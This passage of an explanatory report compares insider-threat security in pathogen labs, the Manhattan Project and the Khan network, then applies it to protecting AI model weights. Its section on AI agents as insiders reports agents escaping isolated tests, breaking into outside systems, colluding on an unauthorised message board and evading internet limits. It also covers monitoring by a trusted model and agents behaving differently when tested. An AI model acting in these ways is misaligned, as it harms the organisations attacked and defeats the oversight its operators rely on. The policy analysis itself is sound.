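| Registered organisations at the end of the year | 230 |
| Organisations registered for the most dangerous agents | 119 |
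| People approved for access at the end of the year | 8,902 |
| People refused access after an FBI check | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |

None of the 273 releases made anyone ill. "Release" is a broad term that includes any incident that exposes a worker to an agent, or in which an agent gets past the innermost barrier, such as a safety cabinet. A loss means that a laboratory could not account for something, and the programme passed all nine reports of losses to the FBI. It did not suspend or revoke any registrations that year. Refusals are also rare, at about one for every 234 approvals, and the most common reason was that the applicant was in the country unlawfully.

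Academic institutions make up 36 per cent of the registered organisations, and federal laboratories only 13 per cent. Most people under these rules therefore work in places quite unlike a nuclear weapons site.

The rules are stricter for "Tier 1" agents, those with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and mass casualties, such as anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. In 2010 President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13546, which called for security in proportion to an agent's risk, with as little harm as possible to legitimate research. Under the rules that followed in 2012, a laboratory must judge whether a person is suitable before giving them access to a Tier 1 agent, and keep assessing them afterwards. Staff must report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. *Trimming tiers* describes further duties, including alarms, extra physical barriers, yearly briefings on insider threats,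 and limits on how many people have access and who may enter outside business hours. The after-hours limit applies to the kind of late nights that made investigators suspicious of Ivins.

The employer judges whether staff are suitable, while the FBI only searches records. This is sensible because an employer sees how people behave at work, but it leaves the decision with the kind of organisation that failed to act on the reports about Ivins.

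### Why counting fails for living organisms

A uranium plant can look for theft with simple arithmetic:

*expected stock = opening stock + arrivals − shipments − known losses*

The method works because uranium cannot increase by itself.

For bacteria, the equation needs two more terms, for growth and death. Both can be very large, and nobody measures them exactly, so better scales would not help. One cell becomes more than a billion after 30 doublings, so a laboratory may have more bacteria after a theft than before it.

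Counting vials gives some warning, and it may have revealed some of the nine losses in 2024. But someone could take a sample from a vial without changing the count. The absence of reported thefts is therefore weaker evidence of good security than it would be at a uranium plant. Toxins are an exception, because they don't multiply and a laboratory can account for them by quantity.

NSABB gave this problem as one reason why nuclear-style security programmes suit biology badly. It is a convincing argument against relying on inventories, but it seems to support vetting staff, although NSABB did not say so. A nuclear site that trusts the wrong employee may still notice that material is missing, but a laboratory may not, so a laboratory's security depends more on judging people correctly.

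### The dispute over a national reliability programme

After the Justice Department named Ivins, the government asked NSABB how to make sure that people with access to select agents were trustworthy. The obvious model was the human reliability programme used for nuclear and chemical weapons, which can include credit checks and lie detector tests. Some laboratories, mostly federal, already had such a programme for biological work. In May 2009 NSABB advised against requiring one nationwide "at this time".

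NSABB's main reason was that, after consulting experts in psychological assessment, it found very little evidence that the additional tests could identify people who would misuse a pathogen. The problem is worse because such people are rare, as they are at nuclear sites. A test that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of honest people, the rate in the earlier nuclear example, would cast suspicion on about 178 of the 8,902 people who now have access.

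NSABB also worried that intrusive checks would drive scientists away. It expected many of the most talented young researchers to choose other fields. Universities might give up the work, and some of it might move to countries with weaker rules. The United States would then have fewer people developing vaccines and treatments, which NSABB thought could do more harm than an insider would. It also thought strict checks might isolate researchers from other scientists and so increase the danger from insiders.

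Nuclear reliability programmes also developed among staff whose projects were secret from the beginning and who took strict security for granted. By contrast, almost all research on select agents is unclassified, and much of it takes place in universities, where people are used to sharing materials and working with foreign colleagues.

Finally, NSABB pointed out that most select agents occur in nature, so even perfect laboratory security would remove only part of the danger. This is true of anthrax, but smallpox no longer exists in nature. Its only two authorised stocks are at CDC in Atlanta and at a Russian institute, so the reliability of the staff there matters a great deal.

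The weakest part of the advice is its estimate of the danger. NSABB wrote that the risk from insiders was probably quite small "based on history", but noted in a footnote that it had not been briefed on the staff-vetting side of the anthrax investigation. It therefore judged whether better vetting was worthwhile without the details of the most important case. History is also a poor guide to this risk because laboratories cannot reliably detect theft.

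The details would have given NSABB's opponents a better argument. A reliability programme can require a review of medical records, which nobody carried out for Ivins, and the reporting of worrying behaviour. It would have done less about the third failure, because his subordinates did report him, and a programme is of little use if managers ignore such reports.

The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) supports at least continuing to supervise staff after they are screened. It observed that people accused or convicted in several major American terrorism and espionage cases had already passed screening, so it considered how employers might monitor staff afterwards. This argument only requires managers to notice when somebody's conduct changes and look into it, even if no psychological test can predict a crime.

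The evidence that security rules drive scientists away is also mixed. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, over 20 per cent of select agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40 per cent said they had spent research money on security. The number of registered organisations has fallen from about 300 in 2016 to 230. But the three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, and the total doesn't show how many others left because of the rules.

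NSABB recommended better FBI checks, more attention to responsibility within laboratories, and a shorter list of agents or one divided by risk. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility*, NSABB's follow-up report discusses video monitoring and the two-person rule as potentially useful for individual laboratories. Either measure would make it harder to work unobserved late at night, but a colleague or someone watching the video might not be able to tell the theft of a tiny sample from ordinary laboratory work.

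The 2012 rules were a compromise. They divided the list by risk, as NSABB had suggested, but also made suitability checks compulsory for work with the most dangerous agents. About half of the registered organisations now hold these agents. Each organisation can design its own procedure, so a university need not adopt the lie detector tests used by a weapons laboratory. But standards may vary, and an employer short of specialists may be tempted to set low ones.

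This seems a better answer than either a full nuclear-style programme or records checks alone. The Ivins case supports reading the relevant records and acting on colleagues' reports, but it offers little support for mass psychological testing. Organisations can also overreact. Banerjee (2019), in *Book Review of "Insider Threats" by Matthew Bunn and Scott D. Sagan*, notes that the book pays less attention to organisations that become obsessed with insiders who do not exist. Hatfill's experience shows that such suspicion can harm an innocent scientist.

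### The programme as a model for AI

In *Catching bugs*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) studied the programme for lessons about regulating AI. They reviewed the published evidence, interviewed three former CDC officials who had worked with the programme, and concluded that it has probably made the country safer. All three interviewees thought registration was effective, although former officials are probably less likely than others to criticise it.

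Anderson-Samways and Acharya most want to copy the programme's licensing at the research stage. Most licensing systems apply when a company sells or uses a finished product. A select agent is dangerous as soon as a laboratory has it, so the programme requires registration before research begins. They see a similar danger in AI, because someone could steal or leak a model during its development. They would require licences only for the highest-risk models, so that the rules don't burden harmless research or protect the largest companies from competition.

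They offer two pieces of evidence that such licensing works. First, between 2003 and 2016 the programme suspended or revoked ten registrations after serious violations. Second, it requires special permission for certain experiments, such as some that would make an agent resistant to drugs. Between 2014 and 2021, CDC received 113 requests for experiments that might need this permission. Twenty did, and CDC refused eight of them because they could have made a human disease harder to control. These figures show that the programme is willing to enforce its rules, but they can't show how many accidents or thefts it prevented.

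The second feature worth copying is a staff of expert government inspectors. Most of the programme's inspectors have advanced degrees in a relevant subject, and most laboratory staff GAO interviewed thought the inspectors had suitable expertise. But one of the former officials said that some inspectors came straight from university and started work after five days of training. Anderson-Samways and Acharya therefore recommend continuous training and advice from outside experts. They acknowledge that an AI regulator might find recruitment harder because private-sector salaries are so high.

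Outside testing could also help. Dugway, an Army facility, shipped anthrax and botulinum toxin at concentrations above the permitted limits. In the anthrax case, its own tests had shown the concentration was still too high, but it ignored the results. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest that it would have found a third party's results harder to ignore. An AI company under pressure to release a model might also ignore its own test results, though that comparison is an inference.

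Unannounced inspections are a third strength. A study of about 2,250 violations found that surprise visits uncovered more high-risk violations than scheduled visits did, and two of the former officials said that laboratories tidied up before inspections they knew about. This lesson may apply less well to AI, because a company that knows the questions in a safety test can train its model to answer them correctly, even if the inspection is a surprise. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest keeping such tests secret from developers and changing them often.

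The study's main warning is against relying on a list. The programme regulates pathogens already known to be dangerous, so its rules are clear and fairly easy to enforce. But a researcher might make a harmless-looking organism much more dangerous without working on anything listed. Lists also go out of date, and this one has mostly grown in response to events. Congress legislated on the transfer of pathogens after a scare in the 1990s, and on their possession after the attacks of 2001. An AI rule that required tests only for known dangers would have the same weakness. So would a rule that applied only above a fixed amount of computing power, as several American AI laws and bills do, although that example is not from the study.

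Anderson-Samways and Acharya prefer Canada's system, which combines a list with an assessment of each laboratory's risks. Canada has especially strict rules for certain known pathogens, but these pathogens account for only 0.2 per cent of the laboratory work it regulates. Other laboratories doing research on human pathogens also need a licence and must explain how they will control the risks of their research, including work that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

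But judging risks case by case is difficult. In 2010 a National Research Council committee concluded that predicting whether an organism is dangerous from its genetic sequence alone would not be reliable enough for regulation for decades. The abilities of a new AI model are also hard to predict. Anderson-Samways and Acharya therefore want to combine risk assessments with checklists and several independent safeguards, and to slow or pause development where nobody can tell whether the risk is acceptable. Officials may also resist risk assessments because they want to avoid blame. One former official said that CDC leaders feared being held responsible for a wrong assessment, whereas with a checklist they could blame the laboratory for not following it.

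The study mentions regulatory capture only in passing, noting that a captured regulator could more easily pass an unsafe laboratory if it had no fixed criteria to check. This is a good reason to keep some checklists even in a flexible system. The programme may also have a conflict of interest that the study does not discuss, because CDC helps to run it and has laboratories of its own, including the one that holds smallpox. An AI agency that built or tested its own advanced models would need someone else to inspect those models.

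The study draws lessons for AI about licences, inspections and tests, but not about vetting staff. Yet AI companies, like the laboratories, struggle to detect theft by taking inventory, because copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. They have to control who can access the weights, record what those people do, and take it seriously when a colleague reports a concern.

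## Soviet espionage in the Manhattan Project and the protection of AI models

In 1944 the security staff of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, believed they had kept foreign spies from obtaining any substantial amount of information. They said so in the project's internal history, according to *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014). Historians have since identified at least four Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. AI companies also have secrets that an employee could copy unnoticed.

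### How the project guarded its secrets

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project, divided it into compartments so that most people knew only what their own job required. Security officers investigated staff before clearing them for secret work, read their mail and listened to their telephone calls.

*WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) summarises the official record. Officers dealt with more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached someone who should not have had it, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless. In 1943 officers traced a series of alarming sermons about uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. An employee who talked too freely usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. Otherwise, the project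 relied mainly on patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front.

These methods worked better against careless people than against disloyal ones. Groves told Congress after the war that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions. Assadi's essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that Groves also wanted to hide the project's huge budget from Congress, and that the FBI and army intelligence, the two agencies responsible for catching spies, were hostile to each other.

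According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history published by the US Department of Energy, no German or Japanese spy got inside the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union was more successful because it was allied with Britain and the United States, and because many educated people in both countries sympathised with communism. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the Oxford philosopher Ord (2022) notes that Soviet recruiters appealed to the good of the world, and that offers of money disgusted many of their spies.

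Security officers stopped some Soviet attempts at other sites. They watched suspected physicists at Berkeley and had some of them drafted into the army, which could post them away from secret work. In Chicago, the project dismissed several employees in 1944. Klehr and Haynes, in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, describe the chemist Clarence Hiskey, whom both the FBI and army intelligence identified as a spy but who escaped punishment. At Los Alamos, the security staff did not catch a single spy, according to Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*

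### Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain from the Nazis. He joined the British bomb programme in 1941 and offered to help Soviet intelligence later that year. In 1944 he went to Los Alamos with a group of British scientists, whom the Americans had relied on Britain to vet. He needed to know the bomb's design to work on its theory, so limiting scientists to the information their jobs required could not keep it from him.

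Theodore Hall, a physicist, was 19 when he volunteered to spy in 1944. David Greenglass, an army machinist who worked on parts for the bomb, passed information through his wife to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Hall, Greenglass and Klaus Fuchs did not know that the others were spies. This made their reports more valuable, because the Soviet leadership suspected a trick and could check each source against the others.

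American analysts exposed Fuchs after the war by deciphering Soviet intelligence messages. He confessed in January 1950 and led investigators to his courier, who led them to Greenglass, who named Rosenberg. The government executed Rosenberg and his wife, Ethel, in 1953. Hall admitted nothing under questioning, and the government dropped the matter to avoid revealing in court that it could read Soviet messages. A fourth spy at Los Alamos, the engineer Oscar Seborer, remained publicly unknown for about 70 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). Never having caught a spy is therefore weak evidence that an organisation has none.

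Fuchs would also have been hard for a human reliability programme to catch. Unlike Bruce Ivins, who had frightened his subordinates, Fuchs worked hard and was on good terms with his colleagues, and his confession astonished them. The best warning was his communist past, and a stricter background check might have disqualified him for it. But the project needed physicists, and many able ones had similar pasts. OSTI thinks it highly unlikely that any security system could have kept out every Soviet spy.

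### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. The Soviet design was almost identical to that of the American plutonium bomb. Historians agree that the spies helped, but their estimates of the time saved range from almost nothing to about three years.

Michael Gordin, a historian at Princeton, gave one of the lowest estimates of the time the spies saved in a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010). David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme, *Stalin and the Bomb*, gives one of the highest. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising his view, says only that the spies saved "months or even years". Ord cites the historian Richard Rhodes's estimate.

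| Estimate by | Time saved | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Gordin | Not much, and possibly none | Much of the information was public, and Soviet scientists rechecked the rest |
| OSTI | At least 12 to 18 months | Spies supplied critical design information |
| Rhodes | About two years | Soviet scientists learned in 1943 that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb |
| Holloway | Two to three years | Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies |

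The estimates differ partly because the same information was available elsewhere. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that left out some key details. Rhodes reasons that without spies the Soviet Union would have had to wait for this report to learn about plutonium, 29 months later than it did. But in 1943 the Soviet programme had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, so it could not have made full use of the head start.

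Gordin and Ord disagree about how useful the Smyth Report was to the Soviet Union. Ord thinks the Soviets learned little from it. Gordin points out that Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet bomb programme, let only a few senior scientists see the spies' documents, whereas the programme translated the Smyth Report and distributed it widely. Both may be right, since thousands of engineers could have learned from the report what they were building, even if the scientific director already knew what was in it.

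Checking the stolen information also took time, because Beria feared disinformation and had several laboratories test what the spies sent. Wellerstein thinks it is hard to say how much work the spies saved, because Soviet scientists redid all of it independently. But checking a correct design is usually easier than inventing one, so the spies probably saved some work.

The greatest uncertainty concerns uranium supply. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway said that in August 1945 the Soviet leadership didn't know where it would get the uranium it needed. Soviet scientists had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany, and the programme's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, estimated that this saved a year in building the first reactor. If he was right, that stockpile alone saved almost as much time as the whole spy network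 did by OSTI's lowest estimate. If uranium supply set the pace, an earlier design would often have had to wait for material. However, Assadi notes that the stolen plutonium design let the Soviet Union make better use of its poor ore.

By 1951 the Soviet project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them in uranium mining or prospecting. Espionage could shorten the search for a design, but it could not replace this labor.

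### The weapons laboratories in 1999

American weapons laboratories still had serious security problems half a century later. In 1999, after allegations that China had stolen nuclear secrets, President Bill Clinton asked a panel led by the former senator Warren Rudman to examine the Department of Energy, which owned the laboratories. The panel's report, *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, praised the research but described a "deeply rooted culture of low regard for and, at times, hostility to security issues".

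The panel could draw on decades of warnings from auditors, congressional committees and the department itself about poor control of secret documents, slow and unreliable background checks, and weak computer security. Officials often promised reforms and then let them lapse. When Clinton ordered better counterintelligence in 1998, the department complied slowly and reluctantly. The panel concluded that the department was incapable of reforming itself.

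Scientists had some reasons to resist. They needed to exchange ideas with foreign colleagues, and a clumsy hunt for spies could ruin innocent people, as the prosecution of Wen Ho Lee soon showed. The Rudman panel thought some public claims about Chinese espionage went beyond the evidence. But these reasons do not explain why the laboratories lost track of documents or failed to fix known faults.

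Congress responded by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration, a partly independent agency within the department, to run the weapons laboratories. This did not solve the problem. In 2012, three protesters broke into Y-12 while the new agency was in charge of it. The lesson inferred here for AI companies is that a research organisation may not fix its own security even after repeated warnings, and that a new agency is not enough if managers and staff keep the same habits.

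### Three arguments about secrecy in AI

Ord argues that researchers need to work on safety at the same time as on capability. Even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, he expects key ideas to leak within about two months to two years. He thinks this would leave a leading AI developer too little time to do what some people have suggested, which is to build more powerful systems first and use its lead over competitors to work on safety just before the systems become dangerous.

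Ord's range fits the wartime dates. A Soviet spy in London passed on a summary of Britain's main report on the bomb about two months after it was completed. About two years after American scientists first isolated plutonium, Moscow received word that reactors could make it for a bomb. Ord acknowledges that the Soviet Union was the only country to spy so successfully and that it had unusual advantages, including communist sympathisers. He suspects that a belief in open technology could motivate leakers in a similar way.

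However, the Soviet Union had detailed information about the plutonium bomb in 1945 and still took four more years to build one. A developer might therefore have more time than Ord suggests if its rivals still need to build something large and difficult. His conclusion is still sensible, because a developer cannot know how long its lead will last.

Assadi argues that espionage matters most if progress in AI depends on a few abstract insights, which are easy to pass on, and less if it comes mainly from training larger models on more computers. Even then, spies could take useful engineering details, though the judgment of experienced researchers is much harder to steal. He expects AI spies to be motivated by nationalism, money and belief in open-source software. Money may matter more than it did in the 1940s, because stealing from a company usually carries a lighter punishment than stealing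 from a weapons laboratory.

Assadi also argues that spying makes a technology race more dangerous by narrowing the leader's advantage and making the competitors more hostile. Readers of his essay disputed the second point because even allies routinely spy on each other. The Soviet case partly supports him. Revelations about atomic spies fed American fears of communist infiltration, and the discovery of an atomic spy in Canada in 1946 may have weakened support for international control of the bomb.

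Secrecy also has drawbacks. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that it can severely damage an organisation's deliberation and undermine the trust that rivals need to cooperate. Gordin's example of poor deliberation is Groves's prediction after the war that the Soviet Union would need about 20 years to build a bomb. Groves relied partly on his belief that the United States had cornered the world's uranium. Because that was secret, he could not tell others why he was so confident, and they could not check his assumption, which was wrong.

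The attempt to corner the uranium supply also damaged trust. Soviet spies reported it in 1945, which gave Soviet leaders evidence that their wartime allies were working against them. Secrecy can even alert a rival to the work it is meant to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to warn Stalin.

But Zaidi and Dafoe's argument is weaker against protecting model weights than against secrecy in general. To debate how dangerous a model is, outsiders need to know what it can do, how it behaved in tests and whether the company's security has failed, but they do not need a copy of it. A company could publish much of this information and still guard the weights. Keeping Groves's uranium estimate secret was more like withholding a test result than guarding weights.

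*Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues for much stricter secrecy. He compares today's AI researchers with the physicists who argued about fission in 1939, when Leo Szilard wanted to keep results from Nazi Germany and Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy had no place in physics. Aschenbrenner thinks that without a change of course, China will get its most advanced AI from laboratories in San Francisco and London. The wartime record partly supports him, since secrecy worked against Germany but far less well against the Soviet Union, which had sympathisers inside the project.

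The law cannot solve the problem alone. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that under the Atomic Energy Act, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if they used only public sources. In 1979 a court relied on this rule to temporarily stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Zhang and Henderson think the Act could cover an AI model's answers, and perhaps the weights of an openly released model that contained such information. But they ask whether restricting information is the right approach if AI models can reconstruct secrets from public material.

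### Stealing a design and stealing a model

All these arguments depend on what a thief gets. A country that stole a bomb design still needed uranium, reactors and years of industrial work. Stolen model weights are the finished product of training, and a thief can run them on the kind of servers that data centres already use. Stealing weights is therefore more like stealing highly enriched uranium than stealing a blueprint, because the thief skips the most expensive stage.

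This changes Assadi's conclusion about scale. If better AI comes mainly from larger and more expensive training runs, stolen ideas are worth less, but stealing weights saves the thief more money. It also makes Ord's warning more serious, since a competitor with the leader's weights could match the leader's current model within days.

The thief would still need many chips to serve a large model to millions of users or to train a better one. The weights also do not include the training method, so a thief who cannot repeat the training will fall behind again when the developer releases its next model. One theft may therefore help a state keep up for only a few months, though it may be enough for someone who wants to use a dangerous ability once.

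### Which attackers AI companies prepare for

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, proposed five security levels. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer's defences could probably stop, much like the design basis threat for nuclear plants.

| Level | Attacker the defences could probably stop | Approximate budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
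| SL1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for an easy target | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A standard operation by a state with strong hacking abilities | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a developer, including hacking, bribing staff and breaking into buildings. They recommended keeping all copies of the weights in a few closely monitored places and reducing the number of people with access. They thought no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would take years and require government help.

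Companies have been fairly open about which attackers their security standards do not cover. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter standard for a new model. It covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. It excluded states that specifically targeted the company, and also "sophisticated insiders", such as employees with lasting access to systems that process the weights. Google DeepMind's safety framework of that year used the RAND levels to recommend SL2 for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations do not show what security the company had achieved.

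The excluded attackers include insiders like Fuchs, who had lasting access at Los Alamos and spied successfully for a foreign state. RAND's table puts ordinary insiders at SL3, but an insider backed by a foreign intelligence service would be much harder to stop. A company may be right to admit that it cannot stop such a person, and admitting this is more useful than making a vague promise. But no American law assigns responsibility for the remaining danger, and the stricter standard that Mitch and colleagues outlined is only a proposal.

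### Theft by employees and copying by query

In the best-known theft from an AI company, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres, but no model weights. He started in May 2022 and, while copying the files, became involved with two technology companies in China, one of which he founded. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

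Google discovered the copying only after about a year and a half. According to the indictment, another employee had used Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States to make it look as if Ding was working there while he was in China. Like the two-person rule, the badge check failed once a colleague agreed to help. Ding also fits Assadi's expectation that AI spies will often have a financial motive.

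In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken secrets about its Grok models before moving to OpenAI. In February 2026 prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies and sending some of them to Iran, though that case concerned computer processors rather than AI models. Neither a lawsuit nor a charge proves a theft. Public cases also leave out any theft that a company did not notice or chose not to report.

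A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into its developer's systems. It sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Developers legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but most forbid customers to use it to build competing ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI has made similar complaints about DeepSeek.

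These companies have an interest in blaming competitors' progress on copying, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much the copying contributed. Distillation also produces only an imitation of the original model, and the copier still needs its own chips and engineers. Because the owner itself supplies the information, distillation resembles Soviet engineers' use of the Smyth Report more than Fuchs's espionage, and guards and vetting do not prevent it. A company can limit accounts, look for unusual patterns of questions and reveal less of a model's reasoning, but it cannot stop answering questions without losing its customers.

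### AI agents as insiders

Companies now give AI agents access to code, internal documents and computer systems that they once reserved for staff. Whether agents have motives is disputed, but they can use authorised access to do things their operators have forbidden, which is the main danger that insiders pose.

Several incidents in 2026 showed that this concern is real. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack and exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September,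 an OpenAI agent in training got around limits on its internet access.

These incidents show that an agent can go beyond its authorised task and that many agents can do so together. However, none involved an agent stealing weights for a foreign state, and instructions to attack computer systems during the tests encouraged some of the behaviour.

The table compares safeguards for staff with possible counterparts for AI agents. The comparison is inferred from the nuclear cases and these incidents.

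| Safeguard for staff | Counterpart for an AI agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Background check | Tests before the agent gets access | The agent may behave differently outside the test |
| Human reliability programme | Constant monitoring of what the agent does | Agents can produce more records than people can read |
| Two-person rule | A person or another model must approve sensitive actions | Copies of one model may make the same mistake |
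| Restricted access | Isolated computers and narrow permissions | Isolation can fail, as it did in July |
| Reports by colleagues | Other agents flag misconduct | They may join in instead |
| Criminal penalties | None | A company can shut down an agent but cannot count on this to deter it |

The two-person rule may protect less well against AI agents than against people, because copies of the same model can fail in the same situations. The earlier figure of one malicious pair in 4 million assumed that one person's honesty does not depend on the other's. If an AI agent misbehaves in one situation in 2,000, and a second copy of the model that must approve its actions goes wrong in exactly the same situations, the second copy adds no protection.

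Using a different model helps if its failures are not closely related to those of the first. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research tested a version of this idea by using a weaker but more trusted model to check code written by a stronger one, then sending the most suspicious examples to people for review. This caught many more deliberately planted flaws than simple checks did. The method becomes less reliable as the gap in capability between the two models grows, because the weaker one may be unable to assess the stronger one's work.

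AI agents also have advantages over staff. A company can record everything an agent does, withdraw its access immediately and run the same model through thousands of tests without invading anyone's privacy. It can give each agent access for a single task and then remove it, which most employees would find intolerable. But the most useful agents can work for a long time across many systems. An agent that maintains the software protecting a company's model weights would need much the same access as the "sophisticated insiders" that Anthropic excluded in 2025.

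## The A. Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took uranium-enrichment designs from the Netherlands for his own country in the 1970s. From 1987 he and his associates also sold the technology to other countries, whereas the Soviet spies at Los Alamos had passed secrets to one government. In a thesis summarised in FAS's *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*, Christopher Clary calls this the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever and writes that suppliers, material, enrichment technology and warhead designs were all outside state control for the first time.

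### The theft in the Netherlands

Khan worked for FDO, a Dutch engineering subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. Urenco uses gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that raise the share of uranium-235 in the uranium. A centrifuge plant uses far less electricity than one using the older enrichment method, and it is easier to hide. Pakistan wanted one because it feared India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974.

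Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, said that Khan asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. The Dutch interior ministry's memo *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (Ministerie van BZK, 2021) reconstructs what Veerman did about his suspicions. In 1975 he twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. The next year he raised the subject with his manager, but only in general terms, because he knew that the manager and Khan got on well. In September 1976 he gave a detailed account to the parent company's directors and an officer of the Dutch security service, about nine months after Khan had left for Pakistan.

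The sources disagree about how clear the early warnings were. Veerman told police in 1980 that he had alerted his managers while Khan still worked there, but a government working group dated his first warning to September 1976. The ministry could not establish whether Veerman had named Khan on the telephone.

In 1977 Veerman showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of secret material. He later told the security service that someone at the firm had suggested burning the letter. FDO dismissed Veerman, the one employee known to have reported Khan, in 1978, citing a lack of work. The national ombudsman concluded in 1986 that the dismissal did not result directly from his giving information to the security service. Decades later, the Dutch whistleblowers' authority found it plausible that the dismissal was connected with his reports.

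The Dutch did not arrest Khan. Ruud Lubbers, the economy minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let him go, according to Dawn's *‘Dutch let Khan go at CIA’s request’* (2005). Chellaney (2021), in *Why the U.S. let Pakistan nuclear scientist AQ Khan off the hook*, reports that Lubbers said the CIA gave the same advice in 1986. The US State Department declined to comment. The claim rests on one politician's memory long after the events, though it fits how intelligence services later treated Khan.

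In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because of a faulty summons. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* records that the government's working group had been unable to prove beyond doubt that he passed on secrets.

### Buying a plant in pieces

Pakistan had two possible routes to a bomb, and export controls worked much better against one than the other. After India's test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Its "trigger list" named nuclear equipment that members would sell only if the IAEA could apply safeguards to it.

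The plutonium route depended on a reprocessing plant that France had begun building. France cancelled the contract in 1978, partly under American pressure, and the plant remained an empty shell for decades. The plant had been one large order for equipment with an obvious nuclear purpose, and a single government could stop it.

Khan's buyers ordered centrifuge parts from ordinary industrial firms. In 1978 a British member of parliament learned that Emerson, an American company with a factory in Britain, was selling inverters to Pakistan. These devices control the speed of electric motors and have many civilian uses, and the trigger list did not mention them. The firm refused to abandon a £1.25 million contract for 12 large inverters, according to Nonproarchive's *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023), a summary of a British Foreign Office document. Britain later banned such exports, but too late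 to stop a shipment.

According to the National Security Archive (2011), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, in November 1978 Britain warned other suppliers of a "potentially serious loophole", and the United States sent the first of about 300 diplomatic protests over three years. Most governments promised to help. West Germany, where Pakistan had already bought a good deal, replied that its controls were more than adequate. Sweden wondered how it could control goods that were not on the list.

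American officials hoped to delay the programme this way and make it more expensive, but they did not expect to stop it. The NSG did not adopt a list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses, until 1992, after inspectors had uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq.

### From buyer to seller

By 1987 Khan had contacts and suppliers in several countries, and he began to sell nuclear technology. Albright and Hinderstein, of the Institute for Science and International Security, attribute his decision to money, pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls. The table draws mainly on their paper, *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, and on Daniel Salisbury's RUSI article, *AQ Khan Redux* (2023).

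| Customer | What the network offered or supplied | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, from 1987 | Designs, samples and later about 500 centrifuges | Iran developed at least ten models of its own |
| Iraq, 1990 | Help with centrifuges and a weapon design | Iraqi officials suspected a trap and said they received nothing |
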